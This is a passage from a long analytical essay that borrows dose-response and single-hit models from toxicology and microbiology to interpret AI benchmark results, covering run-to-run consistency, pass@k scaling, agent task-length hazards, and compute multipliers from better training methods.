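The last column describes right-or-wrong results, so it differs from s²/(s² + t²), the share of the variance on the compute scale that is due to differences in difficulty. At a score of 50%, that share is sin(2π(q − ¼)), with the angle in radians, which gives 95% in the second row and 64% in the third. If 10% of a benchmark's results change between runs, the spread of difficulty estimated from its slope can be only about 3% too large.

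Rerunning a model won't reveal differences between models trained with the same compute. Two such models may each give consistent answers but disagree about which items they can solve, which would also flatten the benchmark curve.

### Do repeated runs escape Rasch's objection?

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch, who developed one of the main models in item response theory, thought that people could not be tested this way. *An Individual-Centered Approach to Item Analysis with Two Categories of Answers* describes intelligence tests given to 1,094 Danish army recruits. Rasch noted that results usually improve somewhat when people repeat a test, and that after several repetitions they would almost certainly recognise some of the questions. He therefore assumed that each person had some chance of success on each item, without measuring it directly, and added that using a probability model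 implies nothing about whether the answers have definite causes.

A language model that starts afresh has no memory of its last attempt, so recognition is not a problem as long as nothing from the earlier run remains in its working files or a memory feature. But the amount of chance in its answers depends on the settings. A model writes one word fragment at a time, usually choosing each with some randomness. If the researcher makes it always choose the most probable fragment, it should give the same answer every time. Two runs would then agree completely, and t would appear to be zero even if small changes in training would have flipped many of the answers. Researchers therefore have to run the test with ordinary random sampling.

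Runs can also fail to be independent. *Beyond the Singular* (Zhang, Cai and Chen, 2025) collected 50 answers to every item from four open models on four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has 12,187 items, so if the answers were independent, the best and worst of 50 runs should differ by only about one percentage point. The gap was 1.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B but 10.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gap for Llama was 18.6 points, where about 3 would be expected. Unless these figures are errors, something affected many items at once in some runs, much as a shared history can make a whole batch of insects tougher.

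### How consistent models are

Zhang, Cai and Chen's formula for the variance of a score separates variation between items from variation within them. Their published scores and standard errors are enough to estimate the share of the variance between items to within a few percentage points.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B: score | Variance between items | Llama 3.1 70B: score | Variance between items |
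|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 46% | 74% | 63% | 84% |
| IFEval | 71% | 59% | 80% | 68% |
| GSM8K | 86% | 48% | 95% | 59% |
| MuSR | 29% | 35% | 58% | 60% |

The larger model was more consistent on all four benchmarks. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, the share was only about a quarter for the small model, Ministral 8B. Its score of 51% came mostly from items it got right only some of the time, so its results on individual items are weak evidence of which ones are hard.

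These models are now old. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EarthRecord*, ran twelve newer AI agents three times on questions about how land has changed, which the agents had to answer by analysing decades of satellite data. The table compares two of the agents' results on 226 questions with the results expected if every question gave the agent the same chance of success.

| Right in | All 3 runs | 2 runs | 1 run | No runs |
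|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 10 | 3 | 20 |
| Equal chance on every question | 158 | 60 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 48 | 52 | 84 |
| Equal chance on every question | 15 | 66 | 97 | 48 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 comes close to having fixed thresholds, since about 81% of the variance in its results is between questions. The figure is about 39% for GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker OpenAI model, which answered 100 of the 226 questions correctly in some runs but not in others. Both models are far from the equal-chance pattern that pure stochastic death would produce.

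Chance still affects the results of strong agents. Among the six leading agents, 35% of wrong runs were on questions that the same agent answered correctly in another run. For example, on a question about whether winters after 2013 had fewer days with snow, GPT-6.1 Sol defined winter as December to February in one run and got the answer wrong. In the other two runs, it used a longer season and got the answer right.

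Models with similar single-run scores can also differ in consistency. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the first-run scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol on 25 engineering problems had overlapping error ranges. Across three runs, Astra solved all 25 problems every time, but Sol solved only 16 every time.

A model's answers can agree across repeated runs of the same prompt, or across versions of the prompt that differ in ways that shouldn't matter. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) calls the first test-retest reliability and the second parallel-forms reliability, terms borrowed from psychometrics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines the two, using 544 questions that are easy for people and come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single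 try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

Either fixed failures or chance could produce that fall. Suppose a model always fails 3% of the questions and always solves the rest. If each failure is in a different family of four variants, the model gets only 88% of the families entirely right. A model that failed a random 3% of its answers would also lose about 12% of families on one pass through the variants, and more with each repetition. Kelly and colleagues also made inconsistency more likely by keeping a starting question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Counting the successful tries on each exact question would separate the two explanations, because a question the model always fails would have no successes, while one it fails by chance would have a mixture of successes and failures.

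## Single-hit models: repeated attempts and long tasks

Single-hit models are chance explanations in which a single event decides each outcome. Microbiologists have used them since Fisher's work on soil in 1922. The same mathematics describes an AI model that solves an item if any of its many attempts succeeds, and an AI agent that fails a long task if it makes a single mistake.

### One microbe is enough

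Fisher's dilution method works because one live microbe is enough to infect a culture plate. If the microbes are scattered at random and each plate receives m of them on average, the chance that a plate receives none is e^(−m), so the share infected is 1 − e^(−m). If half the plates stay clean, m is 0.69, and multiplying m by the dilution factor gives the number of microbes in the original sample.

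Most microbes that enter an animal die without causing an infection. Suppose each has the same small probability r of starting one, whatever the others do. Biologists call this assumption independent action. An animal that swallows d microbes on average then has a chance of infection of

P = 1 − e^(−rd).

Like stochastic death, this formula contains no individual tolerances.

This exponential model always has the same S-shape when plotted against log dose, and r only moves it left or right. In *Transmission and dose–response experiments for social animals*, Conlan, Line and colleagues (2011) calculate that the curve's slope at its midpoint is 0.798 per factor of ten in dose. A probit curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log10 dose has the same slope there. Steeper curves conflict with independent action. Finney's aphids went from 12% to 88% affected with about four times the dose of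 rotenone, but the exponential model would require nearly 17 times.

The way an experiment is run can also make a curve steep. Chickens that share a pen infect each other, so often none or nearly all of a group end up carrying the bacterium. Conlan and colleagues show that this makes the curve steeper and the estimated median dose too low.

### Hosts that differ in susceptibility

Differences in r among the microbes don't change the shape of the curve, because only their average matters. Differences among the hosts flatten the curve, because the first doses infect the susceptible hosts and the remaining hosts are increasingly hard to infect.

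The share that escapes infection is the average of e^(−rd) over all hosts. Moran, in *dilution assay of viruses*, let the probability of infection follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves for positive numbers. With shape α and rate β, the average is exactly (1 + d/β)^(−α). Since r is a probability, microbiologists usually prefer a beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1. It gives a more awkward average, but when β is large and α much smaller, the result is close to Moran's:

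P ≈ 1 − (1 + d/β)^(−α).

This is the beta-Poisson model. Teunis and Havelaar (2000) object to it in *The Beta Poisson Dose‐Response Model Is Not a Single‐Hit Model*. When α is larger than β, for example, the approximate formula gives a higher probability of infection at low doses than of swallowing even one microbe. The exact version does not have this problem.

At high doses, the share of hosts that escape infection falls as a power law, in proportion to d^(−α), which is much slower than exponential decay. Raising the share infected from 50% to 99% takes 6.6 times the dose if all hosts are alike, 99 times if α = 1, and about 3,300 times if α = 0.5. A small α means that many hosts have an r close to zero.

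Small experiments can easily miss this variation. Armitage and Spicer (1956) calculated in *Detection of variation in host susceptibility in dilution counting experiments* that, in one case, about 250 observations would give only an even chance of detecting it.

Brouwer, Weir and colleagues (2017), in *Dose-response relationships for environmentally mediated infectious disease transmission models*, contrast single-hit curves with curves from tolerance distributions, such as the log-normal. At low doses, risk is proportional to dose on a single-hit curve but falls faster than dose on a log-normal curve. The beta-Poisson formula with α = 1 belongs to both families, because it becomes d/(β + d), a logistic curve in log dose with a slope of 1.

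### A test of independent action

*Bacterial Cooperation Causes Systematic Errors in Pathogen Risk Assessment* (Cornforth, Matthews and colleagues, 2015) tested independent action in *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium that kills insects. Its toxin crystals pierce the insect's gut, and the toxin from one cell helps all the others get through. The team combined mutants that make no toxin with toxin from a different bacterium, so they could vary the amounts of bacteria and toxin separately.

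Cornforth and colleagues fed moth larvae 900 spores each, with different amounts of toxin. The exponential model, the steepest of the standard independent-action curves, still overestimated deaths at low doses. The researchers concluded that the data were "too threshold-like" for independent action, meaning that extra toxin had a growing effect as the dose rose from low levels. They did not claim that there was a dose below which no larva could die.

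The error matters when risk assessors extrapolate. In two further experiments, using 2,073 larvae and ordinary bacteria, the team fitted the beta-Poisson model only to doses that killed more than 20%. At the next dose down, the model overestimated mortality by 87% in one experiment and by 160% in the other.

### Repeated attempts at a benchmark item

Suppose a model solves an item with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success, pass@k, is

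pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

When p is small, this is almost exactly 1 − e^(−pk). The item corresponds to the host, each attempt to a microbe, and p to r. The dose is the number of attempts, while the model's training compute stays the same.

Fresh runs of a model should satisfy independent action, but attempts that share notes resemble the cooperating bacteria, so the formula doesn't hold for them.

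A benchmark's score after k attempts is the average of pass@k over its items. The table compares three benchmarks that have the same score on a single attempt. In the first, half the items have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01. In the second, every item has p = 0.255. In the third, p follows a beta distribution with α = 0.5 and β = 1.46.

| Attempts per item | All items equal | Half easy, half hard | Beta distribution |
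|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| 10 | 95% | 55% | 67% |
| 100 | 100% | 82% | 89% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |

With two kinds of items, the first ten attempts solve nearly all the easy ones, and the score then rises slowly until the model has had a few hundred attempts at each hard item. The beta distribution includes items with p well below 0.01, so some remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. Averaging (1 − p)^k over this distribution gives the unsolved share, which for large k is proportional to k^(−α), the beta-Poisson result again. With α = 0.5, reducing the unsolved share by a factor of ten takes about 100 times as many attempts.

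A single-attempt score is therefore a poor guide to the score after many attempts. Pass@k counts an item as solved if any attempt is right, so a high pass@k score is useful in practice only if someone can recognise the right attempt, for example with a proof checker or software tests.

### Where the power law comes from

In 2024, Brown and colleagues reported that average success on mathematics problems approaches 100% as a power law in the number of attempts. This seemed odd because the failure rate on any one problem has to fall exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference by how p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, varies between problems.

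They proved that the shape of the distribution near p = 0 determines the exponent. If the density of problems there is proportional to p^(b−1), then −log(pass@k) falls as k^(−b). This quantity is nearly equal to the unsolved share once that share is small. Under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b also implies a density of that form. For example, if p is spread evenly from zero upwards, b is 1 and the unsolved share halves each time the number of attempts doubles. If b is below 1, problems become more concentrated as p approaches zero.

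After k attempts, a model has solved most problems with p well above 1/k and few with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k, and the exponent describes how quickly that share shrinks as k grows.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 problems from MATH, a set of school competition problems, using Pythia, a family of small open language models from 2023. The measure fell exponentially on each problem, while its average over problems followed a power law. The exponential fall is nearly inevitable if attempts are independent. The power law is more informative, because the spread of p across problems matched the exponent they had estimated from the average curve.

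They also found a way to estimate the exponent with less computing. They fitted a distribution to the values of p, taking into account the number of problems with no successes, instead of fitting a line to the average success rates. On artificial data with a known exponent, this cut the relative error by about a factor of ten. Achieving the same reduction by fitting a line would have taken 100 to 10,000 times as much computing.

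Two things limit how far such a power law can be extrapolated. The exponent depends on the problems that the model almost never solves, for which the data are poorest. A benchmark also has a finite number of items, so its curve is a finite sum of exponentials. Once only the hardest few items remain, the unsolved share must fall exponentially, unless some are impossible.

Extra attempts also shift the benchmark curve when the horizontal axis is training compute. A model with a 6.7% chance of solving an item in one attempt has a 50% chance of solving it within ten. On a normal item response curve, a 6.7% chance lies 1.5 spreads below the midpoint. If each item in the invented benchmark had a spread of 0.6 factors of ten, allowing ten attempts would reduce the compute needed for a 50% score by a factor of about 8, and allowing 100 would reduce it by a factor of about 30. If the items had sharp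 thresholds, extra attempts would change nothing. A benchmark curve should therefore use the same number of attempts for every model.

### When one mistake is fatal

In a long task, one event can be enough to cause failure. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work, measured by the time that a person would need. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

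S(t) = e^(−λt),

where λ is the rate of fatal mistakes, or hazard. This is also a host's chance of escaping infection, with length of task in place of dose.

Under this model, METR's 50% time horizon is a half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work a quarter of the time. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth of it. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25. Ord thought this was close enough to 0.32, given the noise.

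The constant-hazard model fitted human results less well. People succeeded on about half of 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of 12-hour tasks. A constant hazard predicts 0.4% for the 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25% because he halves the success rate once per doubling of length instead of once per half-life.) He suggested that people may be better at correcting their errors, or that the average combined people of different ability.

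### Hilton's contest model

Jacob Hilton proposed another model in *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*. He supposed that longer tasks are harder mainly because they are more likely to contain one very hard step. The task draws a quantity of random numbers in proportion to its length, n_T, and the model draws n_M, which represents its ability. The model succeeds if the largest number of all is one of its own. Each number is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of success is

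n_M/(n_M + n_T).

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of task length, the form that METR already used, with a steepness of exactly 1. Hilton ran METR's code to see how close the fitted steepness values were to 1.

| Agent | Fitted steepness (predicted: 1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 1.13 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.01 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.80 |
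| o1 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 | 0.71 |
| Humans | 0.56 |

The values for all 14 AI models fell between 0.71 and 1.13, and 12 of them were below 1. Hilton pointed out that human times are a noisy measure of n_T, which would flatten the curves. This is plausible, but it makes the prediction harder to refute, since noise could explain almost any value below 1.

The contest model predicts an 80% horizon that is a quarter of the 50% horizon, which matches the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The contest and constant-hazard models differ much more on long tasks. At ten times an agent's 50% horizon, the constant-hazard model predicts one success in about 1,000 attempts, and the contest model predicts one in 11.

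Hilton wrote that neither model is perfect, because a constant hazard leaves out recovery from small errors and his own model leaves out failures on steps other than the hardest. He thought an ideal model would include both more steps and harder ones, but that the data were too noisy to fit it. Ord found it odd to compare only the largest numbers and would have preferred a series of challenges of varying difficulty. He called his own model a first approximation that he expected others to beat.

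### Tasks with different hazards

The two models can give exactly the same success curve. Ord noted in a footnote that some tasks may be harder per minute than others, so the curve for a set of tasks would be an average of exponentials with different hazards. If the hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/h, the average is h/(h + t), which is Hilton's curve and also the beta-Poisson curve with α = 1. A logistic success curve is therefore compatible with each task having its own constant hazard.

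Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall as a task goes on, and the fitted hazard fell in every model he tested. Ord accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026). But it is weak evidence against a constant hazard within each task, because an average of constant hazards also appears to fall. The tasks with high hazards drop out first, just as the susceptible hosts do. The Weibull and logistic curves fitted about equally well, but Ord noted that the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic's.

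Repeated runs can distinguish the two explanations. On a task of length t with a constant hazard λ, two runs both succeed with probability e^(−2λt), which is also the probability that one run succeeds on a task twice as long with the same hazard. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this relation also holds on average across tasks with different hazards, provided the mix of hazards is the same at every length. The curve for success on both runs should then lie exactly one doubling of task length to the left of the ordinary curve. The gap should be at least one doubling if the hazard falls during a task, and at most one doubling if it rises.

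Zhao found no model in METR's data with a gap clearly more than one doubling. In the older data release, the gap was clearly less than one doubling for all five of the strongest models, even when he compared only runs from different batches. The evidence was weaker in the newer release, where three of five such models had a gap clearly below one doubling, and none of ten models did when he kept only tasks that people had been timed on.

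These results remove much of the support for a falling hazard but don't establish a rising one. Zhao points out that mistakes might compound as a task goes on, or that a task's difficulty for an AI might grow faster than the time it takes a person. Distinguishing these possibilities would require testing the same task at several lengths.

### Tests of exponential decay

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tested the exponential form on 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require programming. They measured each problem's length by the average time of its five fastest human solvers. For each AI system, they sorted the problems into six groups by length and fitted a line to the logarithm of the success rate, with the success rate fixed at 100% for a task of zero length.

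The fit was good for most systems, with a median R² of 0.92 across 22 of them. GPT-5.4 reached 0.994, with a half-life of about four hours. Three systems fitted much less well, including GPT-5.1 at 0.47, and Holmes and Schmitt could not explain why. When they let the line start anywhere instead of at 100%, 18 of the 22 starting points were between 85% and 115%, which supports the one-parameter form.

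Six points per system are a weak test of a curve's shape. Changing the number of groups from five to eight moved GPT-5.4's half-life from 3.8 to 5.0 hours. Holmes and Schmitt also left out groups with no successes, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. Fisher had warned against the equivalent omission in poison trials, and here it would make success appear to fall more slowly with length than it does. Holmes and Schmitt's logistic fits gave similar 50% horizons, so the data don't clearly favor either curve. They also point out that a Project Euler problem often depends on one insight, which doesn't fit well with a model of steadily accumulating mistakes.

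*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to the experiment Zhao asks for because it uses generated tasks whose length researchers can vary. Across 10,664 runs, success fell as the tasks grew longer, and the rate of decline depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the model. Among three families of step-by-step tasks, success declined fastest in one where the agent applies a sequence of edits to a cipher. A single wrong edit spoils every later step, so the agent cannot recover, as Ord's model assumes. A success curve measured on one kind of long task may therefore be a poor guide to another, even for the same model and number of steps.

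## What counts as the dose: compute, calendar time and better training methods

An experimenter can know how much poison was in the spray without knowing how much reached the insects' tissues. Toxicologists call the first amount the external dose and the second the internal dose. Training compute is at best an external dose for an AI model, because two models trained with the same compute can differ widely in ability, and a model's answers depend on its ability.

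### Trading one kind of dose for another

Finney analyses a trial in which Tattersfield and Potter exposed flour beetles to pyrethrum extract in heavy oil. They varied both the concentration of the extract and the weight of spray deposited on the cloth-covered disk where the beetles stood. With two measures of dose, he fitted a plane instead of a line:

Y = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂,

where Y is the probit, x₁ the log of the concentration and x₂ the log of the deposit. If only the total amount of poison on the disk mattered, b₁ and b₂ would be equal, because doubling either one doubles the total. In fact b₁ was 4.70 and b₂ was 1.21, so doubling the concentration did as much as multiplying the deposit by about 15, with a 95% range of 6 to 279. Finney put this down largely to how much spray the cloth absorbed. When the experimenters switched to hardened filter paper, the deposit became the more important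 factor.

Exposure time can also be part of the dose. Peters and Ganter gassed 270 grain weevils with hydrocyanic acid at seven concentrations, using two to five exposure times at each. The slopes were 6.10 for concentration and 6.29 for time, a difference well within the error. Concentration multiplied by hours of exposure was therefore enough to describe the dose. On Finney's fitted line, half the weevils die at about 64 gram-hours per cubic metre.

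Both results fit a rule that toxicologists derived from an equation of Ostwald's,

λⁿt = k,

where λ is the concentration, t is the time, and k is constant for a given kill. The exponent n, which equals b₁/b₂, sets the rate of exchange. It is about 1 for the weevils, and for the beetles, with deposit in place of time, it is 3.9. Ostwald's own version subtracts a threshold concentration, below which no exposure is long enough to have an effect. Finney doubted that this was often necessary, since lines in log dose are usually straight without it.

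Inference compute, the compute a model uses to answer, is the closest thing it has to exposure time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) relies on a hypothesis that inference compute multiplies training compute, so that a model with half the training compute does equally well with twice the inference compute. This is Ostwald's rule with n equal to 1. Repeated attempts don't follow it. On the invented benchmark, going from ten attempts to 100 saved less training compute than going from one to ten, and the saving depended on how sharp the items' thresholds were.

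The software around a model also affects its score. In SWE-bench Verified, models work in a codebase through a scaffold, a program that supplies tools and instructions. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with their tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with another scaffold. On a benchmark with a spread of one factor of ten, that gap corresponds to about 4.3 times as much training compute. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026, and performance improved significantly, according to the change log in its *SWE-bench Verified*. It then re-evaluated key models and left the older scores out of its default graph, much as a toxicologist would have to retest after changing the spray medium.

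### Training compute as the dose

In 2024, Owen fitted an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve to scores on the multiple-choice test MMLU against training compute, according to Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson. Their updated fit replaces compute with training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Measured loss could serve as an internal dose because it reflects what the model has learned. They instead calculated loss from each model's size and quantity of training data, so it was still the external dose on a different scale.

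*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) used data much more like those from an insect trial. The data came from an existing collection of models in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Each size was trained on the same 25 mixtures of data, so larger models did not automatically have better training data. The collection included 6,612 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during or after training), with results on 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

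Their method has two steps:

θ = a log(FLOP) + b

score = (1/N) Σ L(dⱼ(θ − zⱼ)).

The first step turns compute into ability, θ. The second averages the response curves of the N items, where L is the logistic function, zⱼ is the difficulty of item j and dⱼ is its sharpness. Toxicologists similarly model uptake and effect separately. Ability rose in a nearly straight line with log FLOP on all ten benchmarks. The method does not guarantee this, because the ability scale comes from the models' answers, not from their compute. The nearly straight line therefore supports a logarithmic dose scale better than a good fit to total scores would.

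Truong and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to the smaller models and predicting which of two data mixtures would give the better 1-billion-parameter model. They used only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate each new model's ability. The predictions were about as good as those from an established method based on loss on three benchmarks, including MMLU, and more reliable on four others.

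The method found no useful trend on BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the questions being too similar in difficulty. The difficulties had a standard deviation of 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on the science test ARC Challenge. Similar difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since Lord's best hypothetical test had items of equal difficulty. More likely, the models' answers to these questions depended very little on their ability, in which case no choice of dose would produce a clear curve.

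There are other reasons to be cautious about applying the result to current systems. The largest model had only a billion parameters. The response was the probability that a model gave to the correct choice, which is graded, not quantal. The item difficulties have to come from earlier models, and Truong and colleagues warn that these difficulties may not hold under different test conditions. The line relating ability to compute used only finished models, because the training schedule makes it hard to say how much compute an unfinished model has effectively received.

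### When methods improve along with compute

Compute and training methods don't vary independently across commercial models, as they would in a crossed design. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third each year. On a log scale, 4.5-fold growth is 0.65 factors of ten a year and a threefold gain is 0.48. If both trends hold, each factor of ten in compute comes with a further 0.73 factors of ten from better methods. A benchmark curve plotted against compute alone would then be about 1.7 times too steep, making the items look correspondingly more alike in difficulty.

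The same problem affects attempts to convert the Epoch Capabilities Index into compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* regresses the index on the logarithm of compute and gets a slope equivalent to about 15 points per tenfold increase. At that slope, the spread of about 9 points on ARC-AGI corresponds to 0.6 orders of magnitude of compute, and the 23-point spread on WeirdML to 1.5. But the regression compares existing models, so some of the 15 points probably come from better methods. If better methods contribute as much as the growth rates suggest, the compute spreads, measured in orders of magnitude, would be about 1.7 times as wide.

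### Calendar time

Developers have published little about training compute since 2024, according to the same paper, so many charts plot scores against release date instead. A date is not a dose. It stands in for however much the dose has grown by then. If the best model at time t has log dose x(t), the score is

P(t) = F((x(t) − μ)/σ),

and it rises at a rate equal to the density of tolerances at x(t) multiplied by the speed at which x is growing. A slow rise can therefore mean that few items remain near the models' current level, or that the models are improving slowly.

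Suppose the invented benchmark has a spread of one factor of ten and the dose grows by a factor of ten a year. The score rises from 50% to 84% in one year and to 97.7% in two. If growth slows at the midpoint to a factor of ten every two years, those scores take two and four years. Steady growth would give the same slower curve if the harder half of the items were spread twice as widely, so the scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

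Separate information about the items, such as task length, can help. Suppose that task lengths are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a normal curve, that models solve tasks up to a certain length, and that this length doubles at a steady rate. The score then follows a normal cumulative curve over time, and its probits plotted against time lie on a straight line. If progress slows, the line bends and the score takes longer to approach its maximum than the lower half of the curve would predict. An analyst could fit the curve to a benchmark's early scores and use the later ones to estimate whether the rate of progress has changed, preferably across several benchmarks, because one would give only a weak signal.

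The lengths of SWE-bench Verified's tasks are roughly lognormally distributed. Brand and Denain report that the people who checked the tasks rated 39% as taking an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, 52% as taking 15 minutes to an hour, 8% as taking one to four hours, and only three of the 500 as taking longer. A lognormal distribution that matches the first two figures has a median of about 19 minutes and a standard deviation of 1.2 doublings of task length. It predicts about one task longer than four hours, slightly fewer than the three reported. The time bands are too coarse for a stricter check.

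However, the rate of progress inferred from benchmark scores depends on how gradually models fail as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 70.2% with a custom scaffold, according to Brand and Denain. By 1 September 2026, the best score in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) was 97.0%, a rise of 1.35 probits in at most 18 months. If models had sharp thresholds in task length, this rise would represent about 1.7 doublings of the threshold, or one every 11 months. But the success curves that METR fits are gradual. With a steepness of 1, a model's own curve has a spread of 2.6 doublings, and combining it with the spread of task lengths gives 2.9. The same rise then represents about four doublings, or one every four or five months. METR's original estimate of about seven months lies between the two.

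The two scores also come from different scaffolds, and the later one may be higher partly because the model was already familiar with the tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports evidence that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to solve them. Such exposure raises the score without the growth in ability that the calculation is meant to measure, and it could hide a slowdown in that growth.

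### Relative potency

A poison's LD50 can change from one day to the next because the insects' susceptibility changes. In one of Finney's examples, insecticides from derris root were on average 60% more potent on the last day of testing than on the first. The usual remedy is to test a standard poison alongside the new one and report their relative potency, which is the ratio of the doses that produce the same response.

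Finney's example compares rotenone with a concentrate of a related poison, deguelin. Their LD50s against chrysanthemum aphids were 4.84 and 13.04 milligrams per litre, so rotenone was 2.70 times as potent, with a 95% range of 2.26 to 3.21. A single ratio is enough only if the two probit lines are parallel, meaning that log tolerances have the same spread for both poisons. Otherwise the ratio changes with the level of kill. A chi-square test gave no sign that the slopes differed, though Finney had first dropped three low-dose results that did not fit. He warned that for poisons with quite different chemistry, relative potency "may cease to have much useful meaning".

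A better training method is like a more potent poison. If it reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, AI researchers say it has a compute multiplier of 3. Multiplying a model's actual compute by this multiplier gives its effective compute, which corresponds to what Finney calls an equivalent dose of the standard. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows a software improvement as a parallel shift to the left in the line of performance against compute, and also covers the case where the slope changes.

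Suppose the old method has its midpoint at 10^24.5 FLOP and a spread of 1.0 in log₁₀ units, and the new method has its midpoint at 10^24 FLOP. The table shows the log₁₀ of the compute needed for each score and the resulting multiplier, first with a spread of 1.0 for the new method and then with a spread of 0.7.

| Score | Old method | New method, spread 1.0 | Multiplier | New method, spread 0.7 | Multiplier |
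|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 22.5 | 22.0 | 3.2 | 22.6 | 0.8 |
| 16% | 23.5 | 23.0 | 3.2 | 23.3 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 24.5 | 24.0 | 3.2 | 24.0 | 3.2 |
| 84% | 25.5 | 25.0 | 3.2 | 24.7 | 6.3 |
| 97.7% | 26.5 | 26.0 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 12.6 |

The new method is 3.2 times as efficient as the old one at every score if the spreads are equal, but only at the midpoint if they differ. In the unequal case, the new method is worse than the old one below a score of about 5%, so a laboratory that tried it only on small models might reject it.

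A difference in slope could have two causes. The new method might raise ability more per tenfold increase in compute, which would steepen every benchmark curve in the same proportion. Or it might help mainly with the hard items of one benchmark, which would steepen only that curve. Comparing the two methods on several benchmarks would help distinguish these explanations.

### Do better methods give parallel lines?

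Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models at a range of sizes using two designs, the older LSTM, which reads text one step at a time, and the newer Transformer, on which current language models are based. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The lines for the two designs were therefore not parallel, and the Transformer's advantage grew with scale.

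Most later improvements seem to have hardly changed the slope. Gundlach and colleagues found this when they took a modern Transformer and reversed four changes made since 2017, including those to its activation functions and normalization. A single multiplier is therefore a reasonable summary of these changes. Together, all the improvements of this kind that they measured came to less than a factor of ten.

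Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 10²² FLOP, they estimated a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM. Ho, Besiroglu and others had earlier estimated a gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. In the reconstruction, 88% of the logarithm of the gain comes from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and quantity of data, two changes whose benefit depends on scale. Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation is long, because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP. A modest error in either slope would greatly change the estimate.

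When the lines are not parallel, the rate of progress also depends on the standard. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture of experts, an improvement that doubles their efficiency. Measured against ordinary Transformers, the multiplier stays at 2, so progress is zero. If the standard is an LSTM instead, the multiplier grows by about 63% a year because the models are getting larger. A toxicologist would see the same growth if the doses rose every year and the standard had a shallower line than the poison under test.

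Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025 at up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They read each multiplier off the curves at a reference score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, so each is a relative potency at one level of response. Better data gave a multiplier of 12.0 and better recipes gave 3.7. They found the two mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the multipliers were independent, the combined gain would be about 44, but their figure for both changes together, 1.57 times a year, compounds to only about 15 over six years. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall, with a combined gain of 7.9 where the separate gains multiplied to 21.7. Adding published multipliers on the log scale will therefore tend to overstate progress.

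One pair of curves in Patel and Han's experiment crossed. The GPT-NeoX recipe did better than the GPT-2 recipe at the smaller compute budgets but worse at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han suspect noise in the scores. They also think that filtering the data may matter less for large models, which can absorb more low-quality text, and that some changes to the recipe may matter more. If these effects do vary with model size, the ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 would not hold at the scale of commercial models.

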